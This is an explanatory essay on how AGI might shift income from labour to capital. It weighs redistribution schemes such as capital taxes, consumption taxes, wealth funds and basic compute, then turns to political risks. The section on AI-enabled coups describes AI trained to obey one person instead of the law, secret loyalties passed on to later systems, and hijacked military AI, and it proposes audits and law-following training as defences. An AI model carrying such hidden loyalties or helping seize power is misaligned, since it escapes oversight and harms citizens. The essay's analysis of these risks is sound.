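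| | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Wealth | 0.75 |
| Shares in public companies | over 0.9 |

The highest national income Gini coefficient on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. If everyone's wealth became more productive at the same rate, the US figure would rise to around 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher because people own different kinds of assets. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and houses make up roughly half the wealth of the poorer half of the population. Company shares gain more from automation than an ordinary house in Kansas City, which contributes nothing to making robots. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of the public shares held by households, while the bottom half own 1 percent.

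The gap could then widen through saving. For example, two people might each own $1 million and earn 10 percent a year. If the first reinvests half of the return and spends the rest, the first person's fortune grows 5 percent a year and reaches about $11.5 million after 50 years. If the second reinvests 90 percent, the second person's fortune grows 9 percent a year and reaches about $74 million, 6.5 times as much. After a century, it is 42 times as large. Today, heavy saving by everyone lowers the return on capital and raises wages, which helps people who own little. In an economy that doesn't need workers, saving no longer has this effect on returns and wages.

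The rich may also earn higher returns. Young companies often grow fastest before they sell shares to the public, when only founders, early staff and large investors can own them. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. New founders now get rich alongside existing investors, but if the founders were AI systems, the owners of those systems would take the founders' share too.

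People without wealth would have few ways to get any. A 25-year-old today can save part of a salary for forty years, but after AGI a 25-year-old without an inheritance would have no income to save from. A family that spent its fortune might never recover it. Poor countries would have the same problem, since they have often caught up by importing machines and combining them with cheap labour. Even if they owned all the world's natural resources, those resources would bring them only about 5 percent of world income at today's prices.

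Trammell and Patel conclude that without heavy redistribution, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest at the start, or at least to those of them who saved the most. They mean relative wealth, and the person in the example who saved only half their income still became eleven times richer.

### Demand for human work

People might keep paying for things because a person made them. If human-made goods and services replaced the beachfront plots in the earlier example, their share of spending would rise from 10 to about 92 percent with σ = 0.5. Most of that spending would go to wages, and the labour share would be higher than it is today.

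For Trammell and Patel, full automation can leave some jobs to people, as long as consumers find the machine-made version a close enough substitute that they don't shift their spending to the human one as machines get cheaper. Restrepo similarly doubts that parents who say they want a human doctor would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child.

Computers have been better at chess than any human since the late 1990s, and fans still watch people play. But only a small number of players make a living from tournaments, so this kind of demand for human performance might support a few stars rather than a whole workforce.

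Saving also limits how far demand for human work can protect wages. If people put 90 percent of all income into building more machines, and machines did the building, wages couldn't exceed the other 10 percent, however much people valued human work such as live theatre. Demand for human work would protect wages much better in an economy that consumed most of its income than in one whose owners put most of it into rapid expansion.

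### Whether capital would take everything

The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), accepts that AI may raise the capital share. He objects that a rise to 70 or 80 percent is very different from a rise to 100. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people, the labour share reaches zero only if owners keep adding capital forever, and they will do so only if:

return on the next machine > depreciation + the return savers require

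He puts the return savers require at 3 to 5 percent a year, but depreciation could be much higher. Chips lose value as they wear out and as better ones come onto the market, and together these might take away 30 percent of their value a year. A new machine would then have to earn at least 33 percent a year, however many machines already existed. In the earlier example, 100 robots build 40 more a year and 10 break down, so owners make 30 percent and keep building. If better models made 38 of the 100 worthless each year instead, owners would make only 2 percent and would rather spend the money.

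This is a good reason to doubt the 100 percent figure, but obsolescence may not be a lasting obstacle. Old chips lose value quickly because new ones are improving quickly. If progress slowed, chips would stay useful for longer and the hurdle would be lower. Scarce land or energy would be a more lasting limit, and landowners would then collect much of the income. Even if capital's share were 80 percent, ownership would matter far more than wages.

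Albrecht also disputes the tax on capital that Trammell and Patel favour. If savers insist on 5 percent after tax, a 50 percent tax means capital must earn 10 percent before tax. Companies will then use less capital, which will make workers less productive and lower their wages. The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more capital companies give up when it becomes expensive. This is a serious problem during a transition in which most people still have jobs. It matters much less in Restrepo's long run, where the surveyor earns $40 an hour however many chips there are. There, the drawback of the tax is slower growth, which Trammell and Patel acknowledge.

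### The assumption that owners keep what they own

All of these calculations assume that courts will still enforce people's claims. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls Trammell and Patel's conclusion "basic math" once the reader grants their unstated premises. One is that governments will respect private property without limit, even when one family owns a galaxy. Another is that people, not AI systems, will own the capital. If AI systems could own things, they would presumably invest better than people and end up with most of the wealth, even if nobody broke the law. Mowshowitz quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it odd to imagine such powerful AI under human control and the property law of 2025. Thompson also expects abundance to change how people think about property.

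Trammell and Patel say their essay explores what would follow from certain assumptions, so this doesn't refute their reasoning, but it does make the essay a poor guide to investing for one's descendants.

Zvi also asks why people with comfortable lives should care that someone else owns the Andromeda galaxy. A common answer is that great wealth buys political power, which the owner might use against them.

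### Why money might buy more than before

Some writers on AI argue that capital will matter more than ever after AGI, because money will be able to buy things it can't reliably buy now, such as talent. Talented people are rare, great engineers can be hard for an investor who isn't an engineer to recognise, and many talented people care more about a project than about a salary. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, two years before Musk founded SpaceX, and had far more money to spend, but SpaceX pulled well ahead.

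AI would make it much easier for people with capital to turn money into results. Once one system can do the work of an outstanding rocket engineer, anyone who can pay for the computing can run ten thousand copies of it, and none of them will leave to start a rival company. Investors could fund hundreds of companies without having to find founders for them.

AGI would make it harder for people without capital to rise. Many of today's richest people began with a skill or an idea that wealthier people needed, as did many scientists and writers who changed how others think. If machines had better ideas and worked for less, a person's position might depend mostly on what their family owned when AGI arrived. Workers would also lose the power to strike, and governments would have less reason to keep them educated and content. In this view, the worst result would be a society that hardly changed,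 even if everyone in it were comfortable.

The argument is more convincing about the gap between owners and everyone else than about how much any one owner could achieve. If every investor can hire the same brilliant engineers, hiring them gives no investor an advantage over the others. Investors would compete for whatever AI couldn't copy, such as launch sites, mineral rights, electricity and government permits. A wealthy investor might be able to buy a better rocket than Bezos could have bought in 2000, but still be unable to get a launch site.

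### Owners without workers

An economy with owners but no workers would still be capitalist under some definitions, but not under those that require wage labour, such as Frase's. Economists also disagree about whether the owners could still make a profit. Marx held that profit comes from workers, who produce more value than they receive in wages. On this theory, an economy run entirely by machines would produce no surplus value and so no profit. Mainstream economists explain profit by scarcity. The owner of a robot can charge for its work as long as people want more robot work than they can get for free, even if no human labour went into making the robot. If the mainstream view is right, owners could go on collecting income after all human employment had ended.

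Replacing workers with machines would also weaken some common arguments for capitalism. People often defend high incomes as a reward for effort or an incentive to start companies. Trammell and Patel point out that once machines do the work and found the companies, society no longer needs to offer these rewards. Owners would still have to decide how much to save, but a government could do that as well.

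They describe an economy in which the state owns all the capital without planning its use. AI entrepreneurs would run competing companies, try out new products and respond to prices. Citizens would receive cash from the state and spend it as they liked. This economy would have money, markets and competition but no private capital, and it would avoid many of the problems of central planning. It would also need a way to close failing companies when the state owned all of them, which socialist governments found hard in the twentieth century.

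For Trammell and Patel, the main reason to prefer private ownership in such a world is that it can spread power among many people. It does so only if many people own something. If each citizen held an equal stake in all the robots and could not sell it, private ownership would give everyone an income and perhaps some say in how companies behaved. If ownership had a Gini coefficient of 0.95, the same laws on shares and contracts would leave most people with neither.

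## Benevolent outcomes: sharing the output and moving beyond capitalism

Even if a few families owned nearly all the robots, the government could tax those families and distribute the money so that everyone else lived well. It could also give every citizen shares in the robot companies, or take the companies into public ownership. These policies would lead to quite different economies, though people describe all of them as sharing the benefits of AI.

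| System | Who owns the machines | How people get their share | Money and markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Private owners | Cash, paid from taxes | Both survive |
| Basic capital | Every citizen, through a personal account | Dividends | Both survive |
| Public wealth fund | The state owns part | Dividends or public services | Both survive |
| Allotted computing power | Private owners or the state | Computing time | Both survive if people may sell their allotment |
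| Post-growth economy | Non-profits, cooperatives and the public | Public services and guaranteed jobs | Both survive, but cover less |
| Luxury communism | The public | Free goods and services | Both fade as goods become free |

Post-growth and luxury communism would end private ownership of most capital. The other systems would keep at least some capital in private hands, so they would count as ending capitalism only if capitalism is defined by wage labour.

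### A 30 percent tax on capital income

Suppose national income is $90,000 per person, capital receives 90 percent of it, and the government taxes capital income at 30 percent and shares out the revenue equally:

$90,000 × 0.9 × 0.3 = $24,300 per person

Someone with an average amount of capital pays $24,300 in tax and gets it all back. Someone with no capital receives the same $24,300 without paying any of the tax, and someone with ten times the average pays $243,000. The payment is a universal basic income, which is regular cash given to everyone with no conditions.

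The government also has to pay for schools, courts and hospitals. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, put US taxes at about a quarter of GDP, which would be about $22,500 per person here. If the tax on capital had to cover all of that too, only $1,800 would be left for the basic income. The amount left would actually be higher, because part of today's spending goes on pensions and benefits that a basic income could replace.

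Growth would help much more. If AGI raised income per person tenfold, the same tax would raise $243,000 per person, which is closer to Musk's "universal high income". *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) finds that the capital AI generates could in principle fund a basic income even in a worst case where AI takes people's jobs and no new ones appear.

### Taxes when wages shrink

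Governments in rich countries now depend mainly on taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise:

maximum revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε is the percentage by which people cut their work when their take-home pay per hour falls by 1 percent. With ε = 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| Capital share | Wage tax that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
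|---|---|---|
| 33% | 75% | 50% |
| 55% | 82% | 37% |
| 90% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 1% |

Korinek and Lockwood would shift to taxing consumption. If the rate were 100 percent, someone with $1 million could buy $500,000 worth of goods, whether they spent the money now or in twenty years. A constant consumption tax at rate t works like a tax of t ÷ (1 + t) on wages and on the wealth people already hold. Because the tax doesn't reduce the reward for saving, owners have as much reason as before to build machines. If people consume two thirds of their income, a consumption tax of about 40 percent would raise the $24,300 in the example.

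In their model, once nobody works, nothing limits how high this tax can go. Suppose the rate were 900 percent, the government paid the revenue back in equal amounts, and people spent in proportion to their wealth. Someone who owned nothing could then consume 90 percent of the average, and someone with ten times the average wealth could consume 1.9 times the average instead of ten times. Private companies, share prices and money would all still exist, but consumption would be much more equal.

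A real government couldn't get a consumption tax close to 900 percent, because people would buy on the black market or make things at home. Korinek and Lockwood therefore also allow for some tax on the returns to capital. A consumption tax also doesn't reduce the political power of a billionaire who lives modestly.

A consumption tax would also fail if AI systems used most of the economy's output to build more machines, because people would consume very little of it. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the machines. In a simple version of the problem, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4 percent a year. With $1 million of AI capital per person, the tax would pay each person $40,000 in the first year. If the capital grew 30 percent a year before tax, it would grow 26 percent after tax, and the next payment would be $50,400.

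These are long-run answers, and many people would lose income sooner. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario for 2030, restoring cognitive workers' pay to what it would have been without AI would cost about 9 percent of GDP. Korinek and his co-authors say there is no precedent for compensating people on that scale for technological change.

In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) says he thinks this is too pessimistic. He points out that US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, while the economy was shrinking. He also extended the Institute's scenarios to ten years and found that workers as a group would need compensation only in the modest one, because in the others the economy grows enough to make up for their smaller share. Some of the help could come from shifting taxes from wages to consumption. At a labour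 share of 45 percent, workers pay about 45 cents of each dollar raised from consumption, so they save about 55 cents for each dollar shifted.

Replacing wage taxes with a consumption tax helps workers most partway through the transition. If taxes take 30 percent of wages, the switch saves workers about 7.4 percent of GDP at a labour share of 45 percent, but only 2.7 percent at a labour share of 10 percent, when there are few wage taxes left to replace. People who have already lost their jobs would pay the new tax without getting the saving, and Tabarrok accepts that they would still need payments.

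### If capital moves abroad

Suppose a robot earns its owner 10 percent a year before tax. The owner keeps 7 percent after a 30 percent tax at home, but would keep 9 percent in a country with a 10 percent tax. If half of all capital income moved to that country and escaped the tax at home, the basic income would fall from $24,300 to $12,150. Doubling the home tax rate to 60 percent would restore it only if no more capital income left.

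Today, capital flight partly corrects itself. As owners move machines abroad, the workers and sites left behind have fewer machines each, so the remaining machines earn more. Once those machines earned about 12.9 percent before tax, owners would keep 9 percent at home too and would stop moving them. But in Korinek's machine economy, each robot earns the same however many others there are. The return at home would stay at 10 percent, so owners would move every robot they could. Tax competition could therefore be worse after AGI than now, except where production depends on land, mines or power stations that can't move.

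A government could tax its residents on what they earn abroad, as the United States does with its citizens, but it would have to find the income and keep the owners from giving up their citizenship. Countries could also agree on a minimum tax. In 2021, about 140 countries backed a 15 percent minimum for large multinationals, although a later deal exempted American companies from the main parts of the 2021 agreement.

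Another answer is to tax AI where people use it. In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a surcharge on each use of an AI model, collected at the point of sale. Tokens are the small chunks of text that companies use to measure and bill for AI use. A company that moved its data centres to a tax haven would still owe the tax on sales to customers in France. Korinek and Lockwood would limit such taxes to consumers at first, because taxing the AI that businesses use would discourage production. People who ran a downloaded model on their own computers would be hard to tax.

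The problem is greatest for countries without AI companies, and Korinek considers distribution between countries the most severe part of the challenge. A token tax would let a poor country collect some revenue from foreign AI companies, but only in proportion to what its people could afford to buy.

### Owning shares instead of taxing them

A public fund that owned 30 percent of the country's capital would also receive $24,300 per person. Unlike tax revenue, the fund's income wouldn't depend on where the machines were. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that a shareholder gets dividends wherever the company moves.

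Alaska and Norway have both built funds of this kind from oil money. Alaska's is worth more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident, and the state pays every resident a yearly dividend. The dividend was $1,000 in its first year, 1982, reached a record $3,284 in 2022 (including a one-off payment for energy costs) and was $1,000 again in 2025. Norway's fund, which invests only abroad, was worth about $1.7 trillion at the end of 2024, or roughly $310,000 per person. The government may spend about 3 percent of the fund a year on average, or some $9,300 per person, and this money goes to the public budget rather than on payments to residents.

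Neither fund pays enough to live on, and both governments had the advantage of already controlling the oil. Governments mostly don't own AI companies. A fund earning 5 percent a year would need $486,000 per person to pay everyone $24,300 annually. For the United States, that is about $165 trillion, close to the net worth of all American households. If AGI raised returns to 30 percent, $81,000 per person would be enough. A government that bought shares before investors expected such returns could get them fairly cheaply. If AGI never came, it would still own ordinary shares, which is why Korinek and Lockwood see public funds as insurance.

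Under universal basic capital, the government gives company shares to citizens, who collect the dividends and may vote at shareholder meetings. Russia tried something similar in 1992, when it gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, some because they needed the cash, and managers and a small group of financiers ended up owning much of Russian industry. This suggests that basic capital would need limits on selling, at least for people with no other income.

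### Computing power in place of cash

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has suggested a "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of a future AI model's computing power that they could use, sell or donate.

If people could sell their slice, most would probably do so to pay for food and rent, so it would work much like a basic income whose value changed with the price of computing. A fixed amount of computing would have the same weakness as ClawCoin, because it would buy less of everything else as computing became cheaper. A fixed percentage of all computing would be safer, because it would grow as companies built more data centres, but it would still lose value if total spending on computing fell.

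If people couldn't sell their slice of computing time, everyone would keep access to AI, but computing time alone wouldn't feed them. The arrangement would have one advantage over cash if owners could refuse to rent out their slices, because millions of people acting together could then slow the economy, as workers do when they strike. But this would work only if they controlled the hardware. If their slices were only accounts with an AI company, the company could suspend them.

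### Incentives to work and invest

There is some evidence for the common objection that free money discourages work, though the effect seems small. In a recent American trial that gave people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, recipients worked a little over an hour less per week than a comparison group. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on total employment, although more people worked part-time. These payments are much smaller than $24,300 a year for life, so a full basic income might have a larger effect.

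After AGI, this objection would mostly no longer apply, because machines could do the work that people gave up. Korinek and Lockwood cite a result by Korinek and Megan Juelfs that governments should make payments depend on work only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as political stability or a structure to the day. Otherwise, people are better off choosing for themselves whether to work.

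Investment would still matter, and a tax on capital income discourages it, a drawback that Trammell and Patel accept in their own proposal. Korinek and Lockwood would reduce this problem by taxing rents, which are returns above what an owner needs in order to invest. Taxing bare land, radio spectrum or a dataset that nobody can reproduce doesn't reduce its supply. But it is hard to tell rents from rewards for risk. An AI company that earns 50 percent a year may have a monopoly, or it may be the one success among twenty similar bets.

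### Dependence on whoever pays

A person who lives on a basic income depends on the government continuing to pay it. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control they give people over the capital that produces the income. From least control to most, they list private charity, basic income, public funds, basic capital, and basic capital with "kill switches", devices that would let each citizen shut down or even destroy particular machines. They offer the last mainly as an illustration and acknowledge that it could be very dangerous.

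Strikes and the need for skilled workers may partly explain why democracy and welfare states spread after the Industrial Revolution, and AGI would remove both. Trammell and Ho think this argument may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already pay large sums to retired and disabled people whose labour employers don't need, and these payments don't have to stop. But most people who now pay for pensions expect to get old themselves, while the owners of robots might never expect to need a basic income.

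Alaska shows how quickly a payment can shrink even in a stable democracy. In 2016 the state was short of money, and the governor vetoed about half of the dividend, cutting it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022, even though the fund that paid it was intact. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount.

Trammell and Ho also ask why the state should choose people's investments when it could give them cash and let them buy shares. Some people might save too little because they expect another payment. Widespread ownership might protect everyone from a few very powerful owners, a benefit no individual would consider when deciding what to buy. A large fund could also invest in private companies that small investors can't.

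AI companies have offered to pay for some of this. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the company is willing to help fund the responses it recommends, and commits $200 million, less than a dollar per American, to research on economic policy. A larger voluntary payment would still leave people dependent on a company's goodwill, unless the company gave them shares or a contract that courts would enforce.

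### DeepMind's comparison of policies

*Economic Policy for AGI*, by two economists at Google DeepMind (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), compares such proposals by evaluating eleven policies on four criteria: agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, feasibility and implementation, and durability across scenarios. The DeepMind Institute, which published the essay in July, describes its pieces as conversation starters and not Google's official view.

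These criteria sometimes conflict. A basic income could raise welfare quickly, because governments already know how to send people money, but it gives them little control over the economy. Kill switches would give them a great deal of control, but no government has built one. Taxes on wages are easy to collect now but would raise almost nothing after AGI. A tax on AI capital could keep raising revenue for much longer, but it would discourage investment if a government introduced it too early. Any overall ranking therefore depends on how much weight each criterion gets and how likely full AGI is.

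A DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, used an automated system of several AI agents to assess 24 policies in scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy without human labour. It recommends starting with a negative income tax, under which the government tops up low incomes and reduces the payments as people earn more. With a guarantee of $24,300 and a withdrawal rate of 50 percent, someone who earned $10,000 would receive $19,300 from the government, and the payments would stop at an income of $48,600. While most people have jobs, this costs the government much less up front than paying everyone. If jobs disappeared, everyone without other income would get the full $24,300, so the policy would become close to a basic income without a new law. The paper calls its strategy "least regret", which seems fair on this point, although a negative income tax leaves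 people as dependent on the government as a basic income does.

### Marx's "Fragment on Machines" and luxury communism

Karl Marx considered a highly automated economy in notebooks from 1857–58, in a passage now known as the "Fragment on Machines". As industry develops, he argued, wealth depends less on hours of labour and more on science and machinery, and the worker becomes a supervisor. Marx called capital "the moving contradiction" because it still measures value in labour time while each company tries to use as little labour as possible. Once labour was no longer the main source of wealth, he expected production for exchange to break down and free time to become the real measure of wealth.

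Mainstream economists, who explain profit by scarcity, would not expect this to cause a breakdown. One might still happen because people without wages can't buy much. But owners could sell to each other, or a basic income could give people money to spend, and in both cases private ownership would continue.

The British writer Aaron Bastani updated this vision in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019). He expects solar power to make energy almost free, asteroid mining to supply metals, gene editing to remove inherited diseases, and fermentation to produce meat without animals. He thinks capitalism can't cope with goods that cost almost nothing to supply, because its profits depend on scarcity. He calls for free public services such as housing, transport and health care, rather than leaving everything to technology.

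Bastani is more convincing about what machines could make than about who would own them. A company that mined an asteroid would presumably want to sell the platinum. If solar panels became very cheap, their owners would earn little from them, but the owner of the desert where they stood might earn a lot. Public ownership of land and mines would solve this, but governments would have to introduce it.

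### AI in a post-growth economy

Post-growth economists argue that rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth and aim for wellbeing within environmental limits. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply this to AGI, arguing that AI systems developed in an economy that pursues endless growth are likely to pursue it too, possibly at people's expense. They would instead have AI aim for "enough", meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any of them to an extreme.

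O'Neill and colleagues propose turning the main AI labs into non-profits with collective ownership, or bringing AI development under national or international control, perhaps in an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Governments would cap the energy that data centres use. People would get more of what they need from free public services, and citizens would choose between policy options that AI had prepared. They also suggest that AGI could overcome the old objection that allocating goods without prices takes too much computation, though it would still need honest information about what people want.

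They worry that a basic income would create a "meaning vacuum", and prefer to guarantee people jobs in areas such as teaching, care and environmental restoration. They compared 417 occupations to see which jobs are at risk. On 2013 estimates, the jobs easiest to automate tended to be less satisfying, but on 2023 estimates that relationship was weak or even reversed. A job guarantee might therefore protect work that people enjoy, but it would also preserve wage labour. In that respect, a post-growth economy could resemble today's capitalism more than a country of robot owners and basic income would.

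It is easier to argue for public control than to argue that aiming for "enough" would make AI safe. Nobody has developed advanced AI in a post-growth economy, so there is no direct evidence, and an AI system could misunderstand a target of "enough" as badly as any other. If only one country capped its data centres, it could also fall behind the others. Keeping a lab non-profit can be hard too. OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015 and now has ordinary shareholders.

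### Choosing to leave capitalism

Marx expected technology to undermine capitalism. O'Neill and colleagues reject the idea that technology determines what happens, and think people would have to choose another system.

There is some evidence for Marx's view. When copying became almost free, Wikipedia replaced most of the market for encyclopaedias without any law requiring it. Copying music became just as cheap, but after some years of piracy most listeners went back to paying, now through subscriptions, because copyright law gave companies rights they could sell. Automation has also so far reduced the role of wages much more than the role of shareholders. American workers' share of income has fallen for decades without any sign that private ownership is weakening.

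Governments have moved property between private and public ownership many times. Britain nationalised its coal mines in 1947 and privatised them in 1994, and technology didn't require either decision. Governments can also abolish an entire kind of property. When Britain ended slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, it paid the slaveowners about 5 percent of GDP, by Tabarrok's figure, and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. A government that wanted to take over AI companies peacefully might have to compensate their shareholders too. If it paid the full market price, the former owners would still be the richest people in the country, though they would no longer control the machines.

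## Suppression: when rulers no longer need the population

A government that took over the AI companies could use their output to make everyone rich or keep it for itself. Every plan for distributing that output depends on somebody powerful being willing to share. Rulers have often had practical reasons to look after the people they govern, and AGI could remove several of those reasons at once.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have no real influence over where civilisation is going. Under the paper's definition, relying on AI counts as permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic way of taking decisions back.

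This could happen in three main ways. A small group could use AI to seize the state. Governments and companies could gradually stop serving people they no longer depend on, without anyone planning it. Or the owners of AI could become something like feudal lords, because everyone else would need access to their systems.

### Seizing the state with AI

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, who may refuse orders that robot soldiers and AI officials might obey. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin, but a general strike and uncooperative civil servants defeated them within days. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but their special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed.

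The 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this danger, as does Hadshar's later article *Extreme power concentration* for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A head of state could have military AI trained to obey one person instead of the law. An AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which they would pass on to later systems they helped build. Hackers could take control of many military systems at once. A small force might be enough, since a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading the rest of an army not to intervene.

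Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and armies would presumably test AI before giving it weapons. But a secret loyalty could be hard to find, and an arms race might lead governments to rush the tests. An AI that wasn't aligned might also turn on the plotters. 80,000 Hours suggests defences such as training AI to follow the law, auditing it for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the best systems.

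Property can survive a coup. After the Chilean coup of 1973, the junta returned many farms and companies to owners who had lost them under the previous government. Owners who supported the new rulers could do well, but they depended on the rulers' willingness to enforce their deeds.

### Why governments have needed people

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that people could lose their influence even without a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar argument, which has three steps:

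1. Governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AGI and robots can do the work, produce the taxable income and fight the wars.
3. Governments will therefore lose that reason to serve their citizens.

This argument shows only that one reason to invest in people disappears. Drago and Laine go further and predict that governments and companies will stop investing in most people unless somebody changes the incentives.

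Kulveit and colleagues support the first step by citing Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for taxes and military service. People influence a government deliberately when they vote, but they also influence it because it needs them. A government that lets its schools decay, for example, will have fewer engineers to tax. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed."

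History supports this only in part, because life can be very bad even for people who are needed. Slaveowners needed slaves, and around 1900 the southern US states stopped nearly all their Black citizens from voting although their farms still depended on Black workers. Rulers also had other motives for policies that helped people. For example, the political scientist Agustina Paglayan has found that many governments built primary schools after internal conflicts to teach obedience. Being needed gave people something to withhold and gave rulers a reason to keep them alive, but it did not guarantee decent treatment.

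Losing that protection could still be serious. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) points out that colonial rule, though brutal, depended on the labour of the people it exploited. The paper predicts that AGI will shift the pattern from exploitation to exclusion, and that poorer countries will matter less because nobody will need their workers, markets or political cooperation. Elites in those countries would probably keep their position because they have capital and foreign connections.

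The second step requires robots as well as software. As long as a country needs human electricians or soldiers, they can refuse to work or fight. Governments also need police officers, clerks and judges, who can refuse an order or apply a harsh rule leniently. AI could replace them too, and could help a government predict and prevent protests. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, nevertheless sees large-scale automation of labour and rising inequality as the main threats to democracy, and automated armies and easier repression as contributing factors.

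Some people reply that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine accept that they might, but ask who would pay for the school. If education no longer increased tax revenue, a government would have less reason to fund it, and parents without wages couldn't pay the fees.

Companies could lose interest in ordinary people in much the same way. In Drago and Laine's account, companies would trade land, energy, computing power and robots with each other and with governments. A café chain might close for lack of customers while an energy company made more money than ever. Prices would still measure scarcity, but things would be valuable mainly because they helped the few people or organisations that could afford them to achieve goals such as holding territory or settling Mars.

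### Whether everyone would lose power or only most people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that all of this could happen without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human approval for every investment may lose to a rival that lets AI decide. A government may hand military planning to AI because it fears that other countries will do so first. Companies that profit from automation can spend those profits lobbying for more of it.

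In the milder version, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people may live better than they do now while AI makes a growing share of the decisions. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to write the laws and explain them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food and housing because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that this doesn't explain how everyone could lose power, because people would still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. Presidents and chief executives would also keep their formal authority. If AI were aligned, they could ask it whether they were about to lose control and act on the answer. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people. He guesses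 that a future in which aligned AI leaves everyone powerless is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a good objection to the claim that all people would lose power, but it is little comfort to most of them. Rulers can also keep formal authority after losing real power. Every British law still needs the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. It took a civil war, the execution of one king and the overthrow of another to weaken the monarchy, though, so this example doesn't show that power can be lost unnoticed.

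Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual decline leave out open conflict. They include only feedback loops that make things worse, whereas real societies also push back. Workers or voters could react to the prospect of AGI long before it arrived, and Jedlička calls a sudden break in society caused by this expectation a "social singularity".

This makes a quiet slide less likely, but who would win is unclear and would depend heavily on timing. People can strike effectively while employers still need them, so they would do better to demand shares or legal rights before AGI than afterwards. Rulers could make the same calculation and automate the police first.

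### Depending on the owners of AI

The lords of a future society might be companies instead of governments. The economist Yanis Varoufakis uses the word "technofeudalism" for the power of online platforms such as Amazon, which charge sellers for access to customers. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, applies the idea to owners of AI infrastructure and proposes a "power shift" index:

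S = (income from AGI labour + income from AGI-owned capital) ÷ total income

The index, S, runs from 0 to 1. In the paper's simplest model, each input receives a share of income equal to its exponent in the formula for output, as long as the exponents add up to 1. If the exponents are 0.3 for human labour, 0.2 for human-owned capital, 0.3 for AGI labour and 0.2 for AGI-owned capital, S is 0.5 and stays there even if the number of AI workers rises a hundredfold. Power shifts to AGI in this model only if the exponents change, although Stiefenhofer presents the model as showing a gradual shift. If AI workers could easily replace people, S would rise towards 1 as the number of AI workers grew.

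The index also leaves out who receives the income from AGI. S could be 0.9 in a country where every citizen held an equal stake in the AI systems, though such a country would not be feudal.

Control over access to AI is closer to the power a feudal lord had. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, suggests that AI companies could stage the equivalent of a national strike by cutting off a whole country's access. If its hospitals, banks and power grid all ran on one company's AI, the government might have to give in. The company could also ruin a business it disliked by closing its account. Carvalho treats this as an extreme possibility, and it depends on how easily competitors can catch up with the leading companies. A hospital that can switch suppliers, or run a downloaded model on its own computers, is much harder to threaten.

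The comparison with feudalism may be too optimistic, because medieval lords needed peasants. After the Black Death killed at least a third of England's people, landowners competed for the surviving workers. Wages rose despite a law of 1351 meant to hold them down, and serfdom gradually disappeared. AI owners wouldn't need tenants to work their land, so they could evict them without losing any income. Carvalho imagines elites cutting ties with everyone else and retreating into isolated palaces, much as in Frase's exterminist future.

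### What happened in oil states

Countries that live on oil income are the closest we have to states that don't need their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than similar countries without them, a pattern known as the "resource curse". Many researchers think oil also makes governments less democratic. Drago and Laine named the "intelligence curse" after the resource curse.

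They quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of two countries with similar resource wealth, each of which had the same autocrat for decades:

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource income per person, 1995–2014 | just over $8,000 | just over $8,000 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Omanis did well even though their ruler could have lived on oil money without them.

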